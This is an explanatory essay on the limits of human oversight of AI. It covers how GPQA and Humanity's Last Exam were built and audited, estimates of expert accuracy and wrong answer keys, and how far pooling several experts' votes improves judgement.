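# Expert accuracy on hard questions as a limit on human oversight of AI

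## How expert-validated question sets are built and why they bear on human oversight

Human oversight of AI, at its simplest, means that people judge what an AI system produces and act on that judgement. Developers of large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, use human judgement in both training and testing. They train models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters score or compare a model's answers and the training shifts the model towards the kind of answer raters prefer. They also test finished models against answers that specialists have recorded as correct. Both uses require people who can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Such people are scarce for hard scientific questions, and some of the few measurements of their reliability come from question sets that experts write and then test on one another.

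Some tasks can be learned without human judgment. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, notes that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, probably makes moves that top players could not recognise as good, but that this hardly matters because the program learns from whether it wins or loses. Health advice has no such automatic measure of success. Cotra's example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which had absorbed a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies and could plausibly have given better medical advice than strangers on Reddit. But if those strangers rated the advice, they might not be able to tell whether it was the best the model could give.

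In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike says that AI systems take on harder tasks as they improve, but people's ability to evaluate those tasks does not keep up. Leike expects RLHF to start failing at about the point where tasks become too hard for people to evaluate reliably. The remedy is called *scalable oversight*, meaning methods intended to let people judge AI outputs that they could not judge reliably unaided. Leike hopes to use AI to help people evaluate these outputs.

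### Sandwiching

A method of this kind is hard to test, because if nobody can judge the model's output without help, nobody can tell whether the help worked. Cotra proposed an experiment called *sandwiching* to address this problem. The researcher picks a model that is more capable at some task than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group then supervises the model, using whatever assistance the researcher has devised, with the aim of reproducing the judgements that the more capable group would have made.

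Cotra gives three examples. People who cannot program try to get a coding model to perform as well as it does when expert software engineers train it. People who know very little about economics or physics try to do the same for a model that answers long questions in those fields. People who speak only English or only French, perhaps with a dictionary, try to get a translation model to perform as well as one trained by bilingual people. They might get help from another model that explains technical terms or fetches and summarises papers, or from a scheme that breaks the problem into pieces small enough for many people to handle.

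In a sandwiching experiment, the experts must not take part until the grading. One commenter under Cotra's post insisted that training use no data from the experts, and Cotra agreed. Otherwise the experiment shows only that experts can supervise a model, which nobody doubted. A commenter in the same discussion made a more pessimistic comparison to a business owner and a lawyer drawing up a contract. The owner knows the contract's purpose and the lawyer knows the law, but the commenter thought that even after centuries of practice, such pairs still write worse contracts than an owner with legal training would. Cotra granted that sandwiching might need conceptual progress and expected attempts at it to produce some.

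Experts must be able to answer the questions, or the results can't be graded. Everyone else must fail on them, even with time and a search engine, or the assistance has nothing to add. Ordinary exam questions don't meet the second condition because their answers can usually be found by searching. GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") is the best-known attempt to meet both. Belshaw describes it in *GPQA is difficult enough to be useful for scalable oversight research* as 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry.

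### The construction of GPQA

David Rein, the lead author of GPQA, describes how it was built in an undated post on a New York University site. A specialist writes a question with four answer options and records the correct one in the *answer key*. Another specialist in the same field, the first *expert validator*, tries to answer the question without seeing the key. The author revises the question based on this attempt, and a second expert validator tries the revised version. Each question gets only one revision, so if the second validator is the first to notice a flaw, the flaw stays in.

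Three *non-expert validators* also attempt each question. According to a dataset description on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, these were GPQA's own experts working outside their field, such as a physicist answering a chemistry question. They had full access to Google and spent more than half an hour on a question. They have scientific training and good search habits, so a member of the general public would presumably do no better.

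Pay averaged almost $100 an hour. In the NYU post, Rein estimates that a single question took 30 minutes to write, plus 15 minutes for each of the two expert validations and 20 minutes for each of the three non-expert ones. That makes two hours of skilled labour, or a little under $200. The project cost about $120,000, excluding Rein's salary.

The non-experts went well beyond the 20 minutes, averaging over 35, partly out of interest and partly because large bonuses rewarded correct answers, so their failures are hard to attribute to laziness. The experts' 15 minutes is only a round figure from a budget, but it suggests that they worked quickly and alone. Some of them might have done better with a whole day. Rein considers buying more expert time per question and estimates that such a dataset would cost a high six-figure or even seven-figure sum.

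These specialists were also not the best alive. People with the deepest expertise mostly have good jobs and are not looking for extra income, so a project like this depends on those who find the work interesting. This weakens claims about the limits of human knowledge more than claims about oversight, since a company that needs people to judge its model's work in chemistry has to recruit in much the same market.

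### What the headline figures measure

Expert validators chose the recorded answer 65% of the time on what Rein calls the extended set, which contains every question the question writers submitted, before any filtering. Rein's team read all the expert validators' responses and found that in 25% of the cases where a validator had disagreed with the recorded answer, the validator later stated or described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases as agreement adds almost 9 points, a quarter of the missing 35, and gives an *expert agreement rate* of 74%.

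The non-experts' figure of 34% is also for GPQA as a whole. The *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, instead attributes both the 65% and the 34% to a smaller selection called Diamond. Rein's account contradicts this for the 65%.

With four options, a person who picks at random is right 25% of the time, so raw accuracy flatters everybody. The usual correction supposes that a person knows the answer to some share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Accuracy is then *k* + 0.25 × (1 − *k*), and solving for *k* gives

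*k* = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75.

| Who answered | Accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choice) | 25% | 0% |
| Non-expert validators | 34% | 12% |
| Expert validators | 65% | 53% |

The 74% figure does not belong in this table because it counts some wrong answers as agreement, so it does not measure accuracy in the same sense as the other figures.

On this model, a non-expert who faces 100 questions knows 12 of the answers and guesses another 22 correctly, so most of their correct answers are luck. An expert knows 53 and guesses another 12 correctly. The model is crude because real people often rule out two options and hesitate between the others, and sometimes a half-remembered fact leads them confidently to a wrong option, which is worse than guessing. It is therefore safer to read *k* as a scale from 0 for someone who guesses at random to 1 for someone who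 never errs than as the literal share of answers a person knows.

The non-expert validators' 34% accuracy is nine points above chance, a gap too large to be luck over more than 1,300 attempts (three at each of 448 questions). People often sum it up as "little better than chance", which is fair as a description of how useful a single verdict is. If a non-expert picks option B after half an hour of searching, B is still wrong about two times in three, so somebody who has to approve or reject a model's answer on that basis has very little to go on. An expert's pick is right about two times in three, which is much better but still far from conclusive.

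The accuracy gap between experts and non-experts makes the question set useful for a sandwiching experiment. Non-experts with a search engine answer 34% of the questions correctly. If some form of assistance raises that to 50%, the experimenter can measure both the improvement and the remaining gap to the experts.

### The Diamond subset

Most published scores for AI models refer to *GPQA Diamond*, a selection of 198 questions. Rein writes in the NYU post that a question qualifies if both expert validators answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. The total cost was $120,000, or about $600 for each question that qualified.

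Selecting questions only for agreement between experts would favour easy ones. Yet Artificial Analysis calls the 198 questions the most challenging in GPQA, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calls them a "higher-quality, challenging subset". Those labels make sense only if the selection also removed questions that non-experts could answer.

The rule selects questions because the validators got them right. This makes the answer keys more trustworthy, but it also raises the validators' score on the questions that remain, so Diamond is a poor measure of human accuracy. LabIndex, an anonymous site that collects benchmark results, lists expert accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%, but it doesn't follow that specialists are right four times in five on hard questions of this sort.

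The 81.3% average does, however, give some evidence of how often experts err on sound questions. If it is correct and counts both validators, roughly three in eight Diamond questions have one right expert answer and one acknowledged mistake, while the rest have two right answers. Nearly one in five validator answers was therefore wrong, even on questions whose answer key had survived scrutiny by a second and a third specialist. The true error rate on sound questions is probably higher, because the rule discards any sound question that both validators got wrong.

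### How Humanity's Last Exam reviewed its questions

GPQA spent much of its budget measuring how often another specialist reaches the author's answer without seeing it, which few question sets measure. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a larger set from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, was built differently. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) describes 2,500 public questions in over a hundred subjects, from nearly 1,000 contributors at more than 500 institutions. The $500,000 prize pool paid $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, with five or more options. The rest require an exact answer, so guessing helps much less than on GPQA.

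Before submission, each question was tested on several of the leading AI models of the time. All of them had to fail a question with an exact answer, and all but one had to fail a multiple-choice question, to allow for a lucky guess. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE contributors (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, published in *Nature*, that question writers made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Expert review reduced these to 6,000 candidates, from which the organisers drew a public set and a private one. A question with a wrong answer key easily passes the model test, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong.

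Human reviewers with graduate degrees in their fields then assessed the questions. Each question received one to three reviews in a first round, and organisers and selected reviewers chose the best in a second. Reviewers scored each question for difficulty, precision and originality with the author's answer and reasoning in front of them, rather than answering it themselves. According to the instructions that Phan and colleagues reproduce, reviewers should check whether the answer made sense as a possible response, but could skip this check if they lacked the background or if the question would take more than five minutes to solve. A whole review was expected to take three to five minutes. The *Nature* version still states that reviewers did not have to verify each solution in full, but omits the five-minute figure.

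Five minutes is a short time to review an HLE question, which is meant to be at the frontier of human knowledge. GPQA's non-experts spent seven times as long per question and still got most of them wrong. A comment under Cotra's post suggests that an easy way to recruit the less capable group for a sandwiching experiment is to take people who could solve the task and give them too little time. HLE's reviewers were closer to that group than to GPQA's expert validators, at least when checking whether answers were correct. The organisers knew this. They offered a bounty for errors after the release and had students from leading American universities work through samples of questions in full.

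Those audits led to an estimated expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for HLE's public set. This rate and GPQA's 35% measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that HLE has better answer keys or more accurate experts. HLE's auditors raised objections, the question writers could rebut them, and discussion continued until they reached consensus. GPQA's 35% is the rate at which individual specialists missed the key on a first attempt, before any discussion. HLE has no equivalent figure, so it gives little indication of how well a single expert would judge a model's answer to one of its questions.

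### Two meanings of "ceiling"

Writers on these benchmarks often speak of a ceiling, and they can mean either of two claims.

A *benchmark ceiling* is the score above which a higher result no longer clearly means more correct answers, because the remaining answer keys are doubtful. The HLE organisers call this a "noise ceiling". In the NYU post, Rein proposes the expert agreement rate as an estimate of it. For the complete GPQA set that gives 74%, since up to 26% of the questions may contain mistakes. A model that climbs from 74% to 80% may have learned more science, or it may have become better at predicting question writers' mistakes. Diamond, whose questions were selected more strictly, has a higher ceiling, which matters because the leading model on Artificial Analysis' page scores 96.3% on it.

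The second claim is about people. An *oversight ceiling* is the most accurate judgement of a model's outputs that human overseers can reach, given a stated number of overseers and the time and help they have. The 65% figure is a first hint of where that ceiling might lie for one specialist who works alone for a short time and answers the question from scratch instead of checking someone else's answer. The figure could be quite different under other conditions.

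The two ceilings can move independently. Correcting every wrong answer key in GPQA would raise the benchmark ceiling to 100% without making the validators any better at chemistry. If each validator had a week and two colleagues to consult, their verdicts would very likely improve, but the keys would stay the same.

The benchmark ceiling and the oversight ceiling are easy to confuse because the evidence for both is a validator disagreeing with the answer key. GPQA's expert validators fell 35 points short of a perfect score, and they acknowledged mistakes that account for about nine of those points. The other 26 might come from wrong answer keys, which would lower the benchmark ceiling, or from mistakes the validators never noticed, which would lower the oversight ceiling. The percentages alone don't show how many points come from each.

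## Why experts disagree with the answer key

An expert validator can disagree with the answer key for four reasons. The validator may make a slip, such as misreading a condition or miscalculating. The validator may not know the relevant fact, because two specialists in the same subfield can have learned quite different things. The wording may leave two options defensible. Or the question's author may have recorded the wrong answer. Validators who slip or lack knowledge would make similar mistakes when judging a model, but disagreements caused by ambiguous wording or a wrong key are not evidence of how good the validators are.

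A question can involve mistakes by both its writer and a validator and still have a usable answer key. Rein discusses one about a depolarizing channel, a process that scrambles a quantum state, and its Kraus operators, the matrices that describe such a process. The question writer had referred to the Kraus operators of a state, though states don't have any, and had also got a coefficient wrong. The first expert validator blamed "a careless mistake" for missing the keyed answer, and explained that a solver could eliminate options with two quick checks instead of doing the calculation. The second validator noticed the bad wording, but too late for the single round of revision. A physicist who wrote to Rein after the release could still tell which option was correct.

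### From 65% to 74%

The expert agreement rate counts admissions of this kind, which covered a quarter of the misses, as agreement:

0.65 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.7375, or about 74%.

Rein treats the remaining 26% as the most that could be faulty questions. This limit is generous because it counts every disagreement against the question unless the validator admitted a mistake. Slips are easy to admit, but someone who lacks a piece of knowledge may read the author's answer and still believe the author is wrong. The nine percentage points of admitted mistakes are therefore probably mostly slips, and most of the errors caused by gaps in knowledge are probably still counted in the 26%.

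Other effects work in the opposite direction. A validator can admit a mistake only after seeing the recorded answer, and some will defer to a confident author who is wrong. A validator who guesses at random will also pick the recorded option one time in four, whether or not it is correct. Both effects cause some faulty questions to be counted in the 74%. Unnoticed validator errors seem to have the larger effect, but the counts alone aren't enough to confirm this.

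### The agreement rate as a benchmark ceiling

Rein's argument for using the agreement rate as a benchmark ceiling is an answer to critics who found a mistake in one GPQA question and doubted the whole set. Suppose that 26% of the questions are faulty, and that models learn to answer the sound questions before they learn to match the faulty keys. Then scores up to 74% still measure knowledge of science and can be used to compare models, but any points above 74% must come from questions with faulty keys.

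Models can pass the ceiling by predicting authors' mistakes, as Rein cautions, because such mistakes are often systematic. Many authors share the same misconception, and a reader can infer the intended answer despite an obvious typo. Rein considers predicting other people's mistakes an interesting skill, and a benchmark can still rank models by it. But a model that matches an author's misconception scores a point for a scientifically wrong answer.

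The assumption about the order of learning is the weakest step. A common misconception may be easier to learn than a hard fact, so a model that scores 70% may already match some wrong answers in the key while missing some questions whose keyed answers are right. The ceiling is probably too low, because the validators' unnoticed errors count as faults in the questions. A developer who disregarded gains above 74% might therefore ignore real progress.

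Rein estimates that between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions are sound, and thinks scores above 74% still mostly reflect ability. The selection rule would make the share 100% if experts agreed with a question's author only for the right reasons. Rein guesses that they rarely agree for the wrong reasons, but calls this an intuition. Rein sees no way to measure it except to have authors and validators talk through every question.

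### One score, two explanations

A short formula shows how much the 65% leaves open. Let *a* be the measured accuracy and *e* the share of questions whose key is wrong. On a question with a correct key, an expert validator finds the true answer with probability *p*, which is the quantity that matters for oversight. On a question with a wrong key, the validator picks the recorded option anyway with probability *q*. Then

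*a* = (1 − *e*)*p* + *eq*, and so *p* = (*a* − *eq*) / (1 − *e*).

If *a* = 0.65 and no validator ever agrees with a wrong key (*q* = 0), then *p* depends on how many keys are wrong. It is 0.65 / 0.74 ≈ 0.88 if 26% are wrong, and 0.65 / 0.95 ≈ 0.68 if only 5% are. Both groups of experts would score 65% on GPQA, but a company that hired them would get wrong answers to about one sound question in eight from the 88% experts and almost one in three from the 68% experts, after perhaps 15 minutes' work on each question.

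The 26% applies in the extreme case where validators admitted every mistake. If *q* = 0, *p* is between 0.65 (if every key is correct) and 0.88.

In practice, *q* is above zero because experts who err will sometimes match a wrong key by chance. If their errors are spread evenly over the three incorrect options, this has little effect. With 26% of keys wrong, it lowers *p* from 0.88 to 0.86. Shared misconceptions matter much more, as does ambiguity, since a validator who faces two defensible options will pick the author's about half the time.

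| Share of wrong keys (*e*) | *p* if *q* = 0 | *p* if *q* = 0.25 | *p* if *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 15% | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 26% | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

The flattering estimate of 0.88 therefore needs two things at once: many wrong keys, and experts who almost never fall for them.

### New experts on Diamond

Choosing between these cases requires evidence that does not come from the original validators. Their listed score of 81.3% on Diamond does not help, because the selection rule inflates it. Every Diamond question has at least one validator who matched the key, so the score would be at least 50% even if all the validators had guessed.

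Suppose two validators each match the key 65% of the time, independently, and admit they were wrong on a quarter of the questions they miss. Both are right on 42% of questions, and on another 11% one is right and the other admits a mistake. These two groups of questions qualify for Diamond, and the validators' average accuracy on them is 89%. The increase from 65% comes entirely from how the questions were selected. The listed 81.3% is lower than 89%, perhaps because Diamond also excludes questions that non-experts could answer, which leaves harder ones.

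A fair test needs people whose answers weren't used to select the questions. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of its o1 model, the company recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, and o1 was the first model to beat them, scoring 77.3% on a single attempt. A news article excerpted by Human Progress puts the experts' score at just under 70% and names OpenAI as the source. The exact figure in circulation is 69.7%, which Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a page in a library of ready-made AI tests, attributes to "the paper". But that page also gives 65% as the accuracy of PhD-level experts, which is the GPQA team's own result. The 69.7% almost certainly comes from OpenAI.

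This score is nearly 12 points below the validators' score on the same 198 questions. Differences in the people, their pay or their time may explain some of the gap, but we would expect a drop of this kind once the selection effect is gone.

For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 20 specialists review the question writers' solutions to the Diamond questions to build a set of correct and deliberately flawed solutions. Seventeen of the specialists had a PhD in a relevant field. The researchers marked seven of the 198 questions as unreliable because a specialist disagreed with the question writer. For several of the seven, one of the original GPQA validators had already expressed doubt about the answer.

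Seven in 198 is 3.5%, which is probably an underestimate, because the specialists judged worked solutions rather than answering the questions blind. A language model had rearranged each author's explanation into numbered steps, and a plausible derivation that ends at the recorded answer is easy to accept. The specialists still revised or rewrote 45 of the 191 solutions that survived. In three more cases, they confirmed only that the rearranged version added no new errors and did not judge whether the original was right.

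Putting both results into the formula, with *a* = 0.697, *e* = 0.035 and *q* = 0, gives *p* ≈ 0.72. If wrong keys were three times as common as Recchia and colleagues found, *p* would still be only 0.78. Most of the 30 points that experts lost on Diamond therefore seem to be due to their own errors. PhD-level specialists answered more than a quarter of the sound questions incorrectly, or somewhat fewer if wrong keys are more common than Recchia and colleagues found.

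If all seven doubtful keys are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer would score 191 out of 198 on Diamond, or 96.5%. The leading model on Artificial Analysis' page is already close to that ceiling, at 96.3%.

None of this carries over directly to the full GPQA set, because the selection rule is very good at removing wrong keys. Take the case from the table with 26% wrong keys, *q* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.79. Two independent validators both match a correct key with probability 0.62 and a wrong one with probability 0.06. Among the questions where both match the key, only about 3% of keys are wrong. Diamond could therefore have few wrong keys even if the full set has many. Diamond's low error rate does count against widespread shared misconceptions, because with 26% wrong keys and *q* = 0.5, about 15% of the keys that both validators matched would be wrong, far more than the specialists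 found.

If the 72% also holds for the sound questions in the full set, the formula gives *e* = 1 − 0.65 / 0.72, or about one wrong key in ten. This is a rough guess that could be off in either direction, because the full set includes both easier questions that Diamond left out and sound questions that both validators got wrong.

### Three audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Several teams have rechecked HLE's answer keys. The most damaging result came in July 2025 from FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature. As Ríos (2025) describes in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, FutureHouse checked the official answers to the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using one of its own search agents and independent specialists. It found about half of the answers supported and about 20% "nuanced", meaning that the verdict depended on interpretation.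 The remaining 29 ± 3.7% conflicted directly with peer-reviewed papers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes these answers as incorrect or misleading, which goes a little too far, since a published paper can also be wrong.

HLE's organisers ran two rounds of their own audits before the release. They used the first to find types of question that tended to be imprecise, such as open-ended questions, questions that relied on rounded numbers, and questions from contributors whose submissions reviewers had often rejected. They removed or revised similar questions and then audited a fresh sample, which led to the estimate of 15.4%. The organisers' two accounts of the audits differ. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* gives 200 questions per round and describes the auditors as students from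 top American universities, while Phan and colleagues give 300 per round and call the auditors expert reviewers. With samples of that size, sampling error alone gives the 15.4% estimate a margin of four or five percentage points either way.

After FutureHouse published, the organisers reviewed a subset of questions in biology, chemistry and health. They used several reviewers per question, gave authors a chance to reply, and put the disagreement rate at 18%. The rate rises to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, if it includes every question that at least one reviewer disputed. More than a quarter of those questions were therefore cleared in the end. The organisers report that in several cases, confirming the answer depended on something only one reviewer knew of, such as a decades-old paper.

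The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers all 2,500 public questions. A team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba had outside specialists judge each question, answer and reference solution separately. The team also had several leading models attempt each question eight times and compared the results with the key. In-house experts then made the final decision, passing 668 questions as sound without changes. Where a question seemed fixable, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs and the in-house experts settled on a final version. They repaired 1,143 questions this way and left the other 689 undecided.

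The 73% figure overstates how much of HLE is broken. Some repairs touched only the reference solution, which plays no part in scoring. Many others corrected notation. Formatting or terminology errors that distorted the meaning made up 95% of the defects in computer science questions and 40% of those in mathematics. The undecided group contains many questions from engineering and the humanities, where the auditors could rarely establish whether an answer was right. The defects they did find in recorded answers were usually serious, though. Plainly incorrect answers accounted for roughly 70% of answer defects in chemistry and 97% in biology and medicine.

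Some of the published corrections show that a wrong key can be hard to tell from an ambiguous question. One question concerned speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes the next words and a target model accepts or rejects them. It asked how often the target accepts if both are the same model. The author's answer was slightly less than always, because graphics chips perform the two calculations in different ways and round differently. The auditors changed this to exactly always, since the algorithm's acceptance rate is min(1, *P*/*P*) = 1. They are right in theory, but an engineer who has watched such a system run might agree with the author. A chemistry question had a simpler fault. Its molecular masses could not satisfy the equation that the solver was meant to use, so it had no correct answer until the auditors replaced the masses.

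### What the models' gains add

Zhai and colleagues then tested leading models on the old and new versions. On questions where the auditors had changed the wording or the answer, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 went from 14% to 52%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 from 8% to 47%. On the full set, most gains were 7 to 10 points.

Dividing a model's gain on the full set by its gain on the changed questions gives an estimate of the share of questions that changed, since unchanged questions should add nothing to the gain. That share is 26% for GPT-5.2 (9.95 / 38.04), and also for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. So about a quarter of HLE's text-only questions had a fault in the wording or the answer that these auditors felt able to fix. This is a better figure to compare with the other audits than the 1,143 repairs.

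The gains of 30 to 40 points suggest that the models had often been right and the key wrong, but they are not independent proof that the corrections are right. The auditors treated disagreement between models and the key as a sign of possible errors, and they let models suggest repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but an expert who sees several models give the same answer may lean towards it. The corrected keys could therefore inflate the models' scores somewhat.

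The models' scores before the repairs also bear on Rein's caveat. The models matched the recorded answer on only 8% to 20% of the faulty questions, so they usually did not reproduce the question writers' mistakes. This isn't a fair test of whether they could, because HLE's organisers had already removed most questions on which earlier models matched the key.

Patterns in models' answers can help experts find some wrong keys. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a model's average score captures its ability. If so, models with higher total scores should be more likely to answer each question correctly. The method flags questions on which stronger models do worse than weaker ones, often because the key is wrong, and experts then inspect them. On nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions turned out to be faulty. The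 method would miss a wrong key if the strong models shared the misconception of the question's author, and it can give wrong results if a benchmark measures several unrelated skills.

### Why the estimates differ

| Audit | Questions | What counts as a fault | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues | 198 in GPQA Diamond | A new specialist disagrees with the author | 3.5% |
| HLE organisers | Sample from all subjects | An objection stands after discussion with the author | 15.4% |
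| HLE organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | An objection stands after review by several people | 18% |
| HLE organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | One reviewer objects | 25% |
| Zhai and colleagues | HLE text-only questions | Auditors changed the wording or the answer | about 26% (inferred from the gains) |
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | Conflict with peer-reviewed papers | 29% |

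Much of the spread in estimated error rates comes from who makes the final decision on a disputed answer. HLE's organisers let authors defend their questions until everyone agreed. Authors know things that auditors don't, but they also have a reason to defend their work, since an accepted question brought co-authorship and perhaps prize money. FutureHouse instead compared answers with published papers. This penalises questions that draw on an author's own unpublished experiments, which HLE's organisers had deliberately welcomed. The organisers also point out that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option listed, and that outside reviewers sometimes looked for a perfect answer. Each side's method tends to favour its own conclusion, and the true error rate for chemistry and biology is probably between 18% and 29%.

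The gap between GPQA Diamond and HLE comes instead from how their questions were selected. Diamond's rule removes questions on which experts disagree with the author, while HLE's model test lets wrong keys through and removes many sound questions. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts that contributors logged had a wrong key, that would be 3,500 attempts, and nearly all of them would pass the model test. About 13,000 attempts passed in total, so wrong keys would make up about 27% of those. The example is crude, because contributors often made several attempts at one question and human reviewers later rejected many, but it shows how a modest error rate among question writers can become a large one in the finished set. Ríos also traces HLE's errors to this selection method.

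### Time and pay

The formula treats *p* as a fixed property of experts, but it depends on how much time they have. GPQA budgeted 15 minutes for each validator's attempt, while HLE's auditors solved questions in full. OpenAI's announcement gives no time limit or rate of pay for its PhD holders, so the difference between their 69.7% and the 65% for GPQA as a whole can't be attributed to better experts or easier questions. A reviewer who needs an obscure old paper to confirm an answer may find it in an afternoon but not in ten minutes. More time and pay would probably raise most of these rates.

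More time does not remove every disagreement. Recchia and colleagues also had clinicians answer 319 American medical exam questions. The clinicians could search the web and reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question, about twice the time budgeted for a GPQA question. Their answers still matched the key only 51% to 59% of the time. On 97 questions, neither of the two assigned clinicians chose the answer in the key.

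The test was harsh because the researchers chose questions so that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, missed the key on 80% of them. Like HLE's model test, this favours questions with wrong keys. The clinicians could also see GPT-4's answers while they worked. One clinician learned about halfway through that the model did badly on this set, and matched the key on 46% of questions before learning this and 58% afterwards. The other clinicians showed no such change.

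Most of the clinicians had trained in Britain, but the exam assumes American standards of practice. Recchia and colleagues could not tell whether the 97 questions were too hard, had wrong answers in the key, or reflected differences between British and American medicine, in which case the doctor and the answer key could both be right.

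## What is gained by combining several experts

Each expert validator works alone, but a developer checking a model's chemistry answers could hire three or five chemists and go with the majority. Whether the group would be more accurate than a single validator, at 65%, depends mostly on whether its members get the same questions wrong.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet described conditions under which a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out his assumptions. Each member of the group votes for one of two options, one of which is correct. All members have the same probability of voting correctly, which is above one half, and their successes are independent. The probability that the majority is right then rises as the group grows (counting only odd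 sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

With *p* = 0.65, a majority of three is right if all three experts are right or exactly two are:

0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 ≈ 0.72.

The same kind of calculation gives an accuracy of 76% for five experts, 83% for nine and 94% for twenty-five. Adding only a second expert does not raise accuracy, because disagreements between the two have to be settled by a coin toss. But two such experts agree on 55% of questions and are right on 78% of those, so a developer could accept the agreed verdicts and pay for more opinions on the rest.

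GPQA questions have four options, so experts who err may split their votes among different wrong answers, which helps the group. If errors are spread evenly across the three wrong options and ties are broken at random, three experts reach 77% accuracy and five reach 87%.

### The same average in different groups

The assumption that experts judge independently is doubtful. People who vote in secret and have never met can still make the same mistakes because they learned the same methods or are looking at the same misleading evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these shared influences "common causes" and notes that they usually make people's errors coincide.

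The table shows three imaginary groups of experts. All of them average 65% on questions with two options.

| Each expert's chance of being right | Two experts both right | Majority of three | Majority of five | Very large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% on every question | 42% | 72% | 76% | 100% |
| 90% on half the questions, 40% on the other half | 49% | 66% | 65% | 50% |
| 100% on 65% of the questions, 0% on the rest | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

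In the last group, voting adds nothing because every expert gives the same answer. In the middle group, adding more experts eventually makes the vote less accurate than a single expert, because the majority is right on nearly all of the easier half of the questions and wrong on nearly all of the harder half. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) likewise warns that correlated errors can reverse the advantage of a majority vote.

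To tell which row applies, a developer needs to know how many experts got each question right, not just their average accuracy. The share of questions that two experts both get right is enough to distinguish the first row from the last, but it doesn't fully determine how a majority of three would do. That requires three blind answers per question. Even the share for pairs can't quite be calculated from GPQA's two expert validators, because the second one answered a revised question.

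Recchia and colleagues provide limited data of this kind from clinicians who answered medical exam questions. If two clinicians who each matched the answer key 51% of the time had erred independently, they would have missed about 77 of the 319 questions in common. They missed 97 in common, so their errors overlapped more than independence predicts, though the clinicians could see GPT-4's answers and some answers in the key were wrong, which may explain part of the excess.

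An error in the answer key and an error shared by the experts look the same in these counts, so it also matters which option each expert chose. If several experts independently choose the same option and the key gives a different one, someone has to investigate whether the key is wrong.

Non-expert validators have an accuracy of 34%, below the one half that Condorcet's theorem requires. A weaker condition is enough when there are more than two options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, List and Goodin showed that the most popular option in a large enough group is almost certain to be right if each member is more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one.

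When non-experts are each right 34% of the time, the effect of combining their votes depends on how their wrong answers are distributed. If 22% choose each of the three wrong options, three votes raise accuracy only to 37%, but a hundred votes raise it to nearly 90%. If 40% choose one tempting wrong option and 13% choose each of the other two, three votes raise accuracy to 35%, but the most common answer among a thousand votes is almost always wrong.

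GPQA's 34% is an average that probably includes questions of both kinds. I expect the second kind to be common, because a good question writer includes a tempting wrong option and people who search the web for the same terms find the same misleading pages.

### Pooled diagnoses

Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024) tested voting in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, using diagnoses that British family doctors had made independently in two earlier studies. A computer put the doctors into groups of three to nine, and each group's answer was its most common diagnosis.

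In one study, the doctors read written cases and averaged 63% unaided, close to the figure for GPQA's expert validators. Voting raised accuracy on eight of the nine cases and lowered it on the other. In the other study, actors played the patients, and the doctors averaged 48%. Voting lowered accuracy on five of the twelve cases. It raised the average in both studies, but it tended to do worse on harder cases, as in the middle row of the table.

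Trusting one member of the group instead worked less well. The most confident doctor's diagnosis was only slightly better than average on the written cases and no better with the actors. Following the most experienced doctor generally reduced accuracy.

*Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) found a larger benefit among 2,069 doctors and medical students who solved 1,572 teaching cases online. Each person could list several diagnoses in order, and an answer counted as correct if any of the first three matched. Individuals scored 62.5%, and the combined lists of nine people scored 85.6%.

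Even groups of two gained 12.5 points, which plain voting can't produce. A combined list can include a diagnosis that one member left out, so some of the benefit comes from having more guesses. But when each person contributed one diagnosis and the group could give only one, groups of nine beat individuals by almost 20 points.

Pairs of non-specialists in this study also beat single specialists on cases in the specialists' own field, by 77.7% to 66.3%. This doesn't mean that two physicists could replace a chemist on GPQA, because the non-specialists here were only slightly behind the specialists when working alone, at 63.9%, whereas GPQA's non-experts were 31 points behind its experts.

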